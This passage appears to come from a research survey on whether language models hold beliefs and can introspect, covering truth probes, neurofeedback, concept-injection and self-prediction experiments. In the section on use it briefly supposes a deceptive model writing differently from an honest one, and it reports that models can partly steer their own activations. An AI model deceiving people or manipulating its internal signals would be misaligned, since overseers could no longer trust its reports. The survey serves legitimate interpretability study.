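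- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the state works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state, as it would on a belief, to decide what to write.

Researchers use probes to look inside a language model because the usual ways of measuring belief don't work on it. For example, economists can learn what people believe from the bets they accept because people want to win, but a language model doesn't benefit from winning a bet.

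Accuracy is the requirement that truth directions meet best, at least for simple facts. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only where the model should have true beliefs, so a probe's poor results on counting five cities matter little if the model can't do the counting. They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, since a model trained on misleading text could be reasonable and wrong. They rejected this because reasonableness is harder to test, and because true beliefs are what would explain a model's success.

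The record on coherence is mixed. In the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes give consistent verdicts on city statements and their negations, but Haller and colleagues found that typos and unusual word order weaken the signal. Coherence is also stricter than accuracy. Suppose a probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.6 and "Paris is in France and Rome is in Italy" a probability of 0.9. Both verdicts are correct, but they are incoherent, because two claims can't be more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. Coherence doesn't single out truth, either. For any statement x and any property P,

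Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1

so a probe that detects "true and commonly believed" can be perfectly coherent.

Researchers disagree most about uniformity, since probes transfer well between some subjects and badly between others. Herrmann and Levinstein treat it as a practical requirement, because a model that represented truth differently for each subject might still track the truth, but nobody could read its beliefs on a new subject. A representation would also count as uniform if researchers found a rule for which layer and direction to read for each kind of statement, so the changes with depth that Poulis and colleagues found don't rule out uniformity.

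Role-play is another test for probes, because an actor who plays a flat-earther still believes that the Earth is round. Von Klinski and colleagues found that many of the earlier probes they tested failed when models played such characters, and they call for training data that separates truth from the concepts that usually accompany it. The failures may therefore come from how researchers trained the probes, so they don't show that the models lack a stable signal.

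Use has the weakest support. Marks and Tegmark's steering changed whether LLaMA-2 models labelled statements true or false, but a belief should affect more than labels. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and asks the model what to take out in the rain. If the model recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was using that activation as a belief. Ying and colleagues' steering experiment on factual questions came closer to such a test, but its effects were tiny. The test is also hard to interpret because a belief's effects depend on the model's goals. An honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from true beliefs but would write different things.

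Even a truth direction that met all four conditions would give a model beliefs about Paris and umbrellas, and not about itself.

### Why privileged access is not enough

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) defines introspection as a capacity to inspect one's own internal states and sets two conditions for it. The first is privileged access, which means that the model's report must depend on information in its states that the input alone doesn't provide. The second is second-order computation, which means that the report must come from a state that represents another of the model's states, such as "my answer was a guess".

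A system can meet the first condition without the second. Suppose a program prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation vector exceeds some threshold. If tampering makes activations longer, the reports will be reliable, and nobody who saw only the input could make them. But the program only measures a length and prints a fixed sentence. Similarly, a model that judges whether a film review is positive relies on its hidden states, as it does for every task, but nobody thinks it is introspecting on its sentiment representations.

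Singh and colleagues compare the difference to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. They also draw on the philosopher William Ramsey, who argued that calling something a representation should explain more than calling it a reliable link in a causal chain. For example, the metal strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature and trips a switch, and we can explain this without saying that the strip represents anything.

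A model's input and weights completely determine its hidden states, so anyone with a copy of the weights could compute those states from the input. For privileged access, "not recoverable from the input" must therefore mean not recoverable by an observer with limited means. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* makes this precise by requiring the model's reports to be more reliable than any process a third party could run with as little computation.

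### Predicting labels made from activations

Singh and colleagues re-examined three studies that reported introspection or something close to it. One was *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), in which Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues adapted neurofeedback, a technique in which people watch a readout of their own brain activity and learn to change it. They ran sentences about moral and immoral acts through Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, measured each sentence's activations along a chosen direction, and converted the result into a label of 0 or 1. Then they showed each model a series of sentences with their labels and asked it to label a new one.

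Llama-3.1-8B got better at this as the number of examples grew. It did best when the direction came from a probe for morality, less well on principal components, and worst on components that explained little of the variation. Its predictions were far from the best the activations would allow. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor a small part of their internal activity.

But a model that can tell moral acts from immoral ones could predict most of the morality labels from the sentences. To test this, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before training the probe, which gave them an arbitrary direction that still assigned a label to every activation. The models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label. For the principal components, linear probes on the input embeddings (the token vectors before any layer has processed them) did at least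 as well as the models. Both results held in Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the drop after shuffling also appeared in a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters.

The embedding result shows that the task doesn't require privileged access. The shuffled-label result is harder to interpret, because a model might have access to directions that matter in its processing but not to random ones, just as people can't report the activity of an arbitrary set of neurons.

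Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to write sentences that would push their activations towards a given label, and the models often succeeded. However, a model can do this by writing about something immoral. Aoki and colleagues therefore argue that such experiments don't ensure that the model has privileged access to what it is supposed to control. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) separates this trivial method from two that would count as control. A model could choose sentences by consulting its own activations, or it could change how it processes a sentence, regardless of who wrote it. As the paper's title indicates, the control it found was limited.

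Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, used labels that are harder to guess from a sentence's meaning. They gave models questions with a false suggestion, such as "According to Encyclopedia Britannica, the capital of France is New York", and measured how strongly each answer was present while the model reasoned:

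1. Take an activation from the model's reasoning and insert it into a separate prompt, "Sure, I'll tell you about x", in place of "x".
2. Let the model continue, and check whether it mentions Paris or New York.
3. Repeat this for many layers and positions. An answer's dominance is the share of activations that lead to a mention of it.

Singh and colleagues sorted the dominance scores into low, medium and high, and asked the model to predict the category for new questions after 30 labelled examples. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.33. They then trained linear probes on only the input embeddings of two names. The probes had no access to the rest of the prompt, so they couldn't detect any conflict.

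| Predictor | Llama 3 70B, true answer | Llama 3 70B, false answer | Gemma 3 27B, true answer | Gemma 3 27B, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Probe on the subject and the false answer | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Probe on both answers | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The probes did as well as the models or better, perhaps because common names are more dominant than rare ones. But the comparison isn't quite even, because the probes could learn from up to 450 examples and the models had 30. The embeddings are also part of the model and may reflect what it learned in training, so a probe that reads them isn't completely independent of the model.

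This might explain another of Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues' results. On questions where Llama's and Gemma's dominance scores differed, each model predicted its own scores better than the other's. That suggests the predictions draw on information specific to each model, but it could be as simple as how familiar a name is to that model.

They also inserted an activation encoding the false answer while Gemma was making its prediction. The share of "high" predictions for that answer rose from 17 to 47 percent, although the text was unchanged. Inserting an unrelated belief had little effect. The predictions therefore depend on the model's internal state. Singh and colleagues reply that if the model predicts dominance from the names, changing its representation of a name will change the prediction even without any monitoring. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues agree that confirming a second-order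 mechanism would require studying how the model computes its reports.

Their last piece of evidence comes from behaviour. When told to trust the user over its own knowledge, Llama adopted the false answer in 39 percent of cases with little internal conflict and 53 percent of cases with a lot. When told to trust its own knowledge, the rate fell from 11 to 7 percent as conflict increased. Llama may detect the conflict and use the instruction to resolve it. A simpler explanation is that when two answers are about equally strong, any instruction can tip the balance, even if Llama doesn't detect the conflict.

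### Noticing an injected concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey avoided the problem of clues in the text by changing the activations directly. He made a vector for a word such as "bread" by taking a Claude model's activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. He told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into its mind, added the vector to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

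At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept on about 20 percent of trials. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The vectors didn't make it answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, so the reports weren't simply a general push toward yes.

In a second experiment, which didn't ask the model to introspect, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called the word an accident. When he injected the word's vector into activations from before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as intended. Injecting it after the reply didn't have a similar effect. This suggests that the model's answer depends partly on an earlier state that resembles a plan to say the word.

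Singh and colleagues accept that injection experiments meet the privileged access condition, but they question what the model detects. In Lindsey's main experiment, the model is in an unusual state on every injection trial, so they added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often classified these trials as injections too. When the options included "the text was manipulated", Llama did little better than chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen strongly favored the answer that nothing had happened.

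So these models seem to detect that something is odd, but not what kind of oddity it is. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on Lindsey's Claude models. They also acknowledge that failing it doesn't rule out introspection, because a system could monitor its thoughts without knowing where they came from, just as people don't always know why a song is stuck in their head.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, reached a similar conclusion with large open-weight models. The models could detect that something had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept, and they often wrongly named a common one instead.

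Detecting an anomaly could still involve a real monitoring mechanism. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that detection relies on MLP computations spread over many directions, rather than on a single linear direction that injections happen to push along. These computations include features that carry evidence of an anomaly and others that act as gates. This is more complex than a length detector that triggers a sentence. The finding gives researchers specific features to test, but it doesn't yet show that any of them represents the model's own processing as abnormal.

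### Less demanding standards

Singh and colleagues' second condition comes from one family of theories, which hold that people know their own minds through an inner sense or through thoughts about their thoughts. Other philosophers think self-knowledge is less special. Peter Carruthers argues that we interpret ourselves much as we interpret other people. Alex Byrne argues that we find out whether we believe something by considering whether it is true. For example, you find out whether you believe it will rain by looking at the sky. On Byrne's view, a model could find out whether it knows a country's capital by trying to recall it, without a separate monitor.

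Functional definitions of self-knowledge are only about what a report depends on. Lindsey's first three criteria are functional: the report must be accurate, it must change if the state it describes changes, and the state must influence it internally, so that the model isn't just drawing conclusions from its own earlier words. These criteria may be all that matters to someone deciding whether to trust a model's "I'm not sure". But Lindsey adds a fourth, that the report must come from an internal representation of the state, and says that his experiments don't show this directly. He and Singh and colleagues disagree less about this second-order condition than the titles of their papers suggest.

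*Looking Inward*, by Binder and colleagues, used a functional standard and found that fine-tuned models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could predict it. A model could do this by simulating itself, working out what it would answer and then checking the property in question, such as whether the answer begins with a vowel. Singh and colleagues count this as privileged access without second-order computation. Yet people often do the same when asked what they would do in some situation, and we usually call the result self-knowledge.

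*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-controlled positive result that Singh and colleagues discuss. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for imaginary people, such as which flat to buy, according to random weights on five attributes. The weights never appeared in the training data. When asked how much each attribute mattered, the models gave answers that correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. The correlation was close to zero for models without this training, so common sense about flats can't explain the result. However, the models could have learned a fact such as "I care about ceiling height" during training and then recalled it like any other fact.

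Human judgements of knowing raise a problem for strict standards of self-knowledge. Koriat, a psychologist whom Seo and colleagues cite, argued in 1997 that people use cues such as familiarity to judge how well they have learned something, rather than inspecting the memory itself. A student who has reread a chapter five times may feel sure of remembering it and then fail the test. If people know what they know only through such cues, it seems unfair to disqualify a model for using them. Singh and colleagues conclude instead that apparent self-knowledge is often a shallow heuristic in people too.

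The two lessons are compatible if we separate cues that anyone can use, such as a village's obscurity, from a sense of familiarity that depends on one's own past. A model that relied on its own sense of familiarity could meet the privileged access condition, and its judgements would be about as good an example of knowing what one knows as many human judgements are. It still wouldn't meet the second-order condition, because a model can be familiar with a name without representing that familiarity.

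Researchers who study animals have had a similar dispute. Experiments seemed to show that some animals monitor their own uncertainty, but critics explained the same behaviour without assuming that the animals have mental states about their other mental states. Singh and colleagues write that progress required evidence from the brain as well as from behaviour. Internal evidence is easier to get from language models, because researchers can record and change every activation.

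### The correctness direction

These standards require different kinds of evidence, and a probe can provide only some of it.

| Condition | What could show that a correctness direction meets it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | A probe, tested on new questions |
| Coherence | A probe, tested on rewordings of the same question |
| Uniformity | A probe, tested on new subjects |
| Privileged access | A self-probe, compared with peer probes and text classifiers |
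| Use | Steering or erasure |
| Grounded report | The model's own statements, before and after an intervention |
| Second-order computation | Evidence of a monitoring mechanism separate from recall |

The correctness direction does fairly well on accuracy and uniformity within factual recall, but badly on school mathematics problems. Its coherence is less certain, because Tamoyan and colleagues' similar probe on Gemma 2 2B became much less accurate when the prompt included other facts about the same entity. Privileged access has modest support, because self-probes do slightly better than peer probes on factual questions.

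Ferrando and colleagues' feature for unknown names affects whether Gemma 2 models decline to answer. There is weaker evidence that models use the correctness direction, a related signal, because Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues didn't steer along it. A readable signal can also have little to do with abstaining, as the probe for unanswerable questions showed, so each signal needs its own test of whether the model uses it.

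A grounded report needs the model's words as well as its activations. Park and colleagues made such reports more accurate through training and traced the gains to a small share of the weight changes. They suggest this might point to a specialised part of the network for self-knowledge, which would be the kind of separable mechanism the second-order condition requires. But a few weight changes could also just connect an existing familiarity signal to the word "yes".

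It is also unclear what the correctness direction represents, if it represents anything. When a model confidently gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, a probe may predict that the answer is right. If the direction means "my answer will be right", this is a misrepresentation, which Harding's conditions allow, but if it means "I have retrieved a strong answer", it is accurate. The probe's score is the same under both readings, because the researcher chose the label. The second reading is arguably the better candidate for self-knowledge, because it concerns only the model, while being right also depends on where Obama was born.

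Singh and colleagues suggest three kinds of evidence that would help, though none would be conclusive. A signal about the model's own processing should generalise across the relevant cases, later processes should use it as information about that processing, and researchers should be able to separate what it represents from the cue that triggers it. Ferrando and colleagues' feature partly meets the first two criteria, since it works for players, films, cities and songs and affects both refusals and attention.

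Researchers could test whether a feature that seems to mark known people tracks what the model has learned about them or only how familiar their names are. They could train a model on text that mentions some invented people hundreds of times without describing them, and others only a few times but with their birthplaces stated clearly enough to learn. They would then ask the model for the birthplaces. If the feature is active for the often-mentioned people, it tracks familiar names. If it is active for the people whose birthplaces the model has learned, it tracks something closer to the state of the model's memory. They would still need to test whether the model uses that signal as information about itself, for instance by changing the signal and seeing whether the model's refusals, stated confidence and decisions to look things up all shift in a consistent way.
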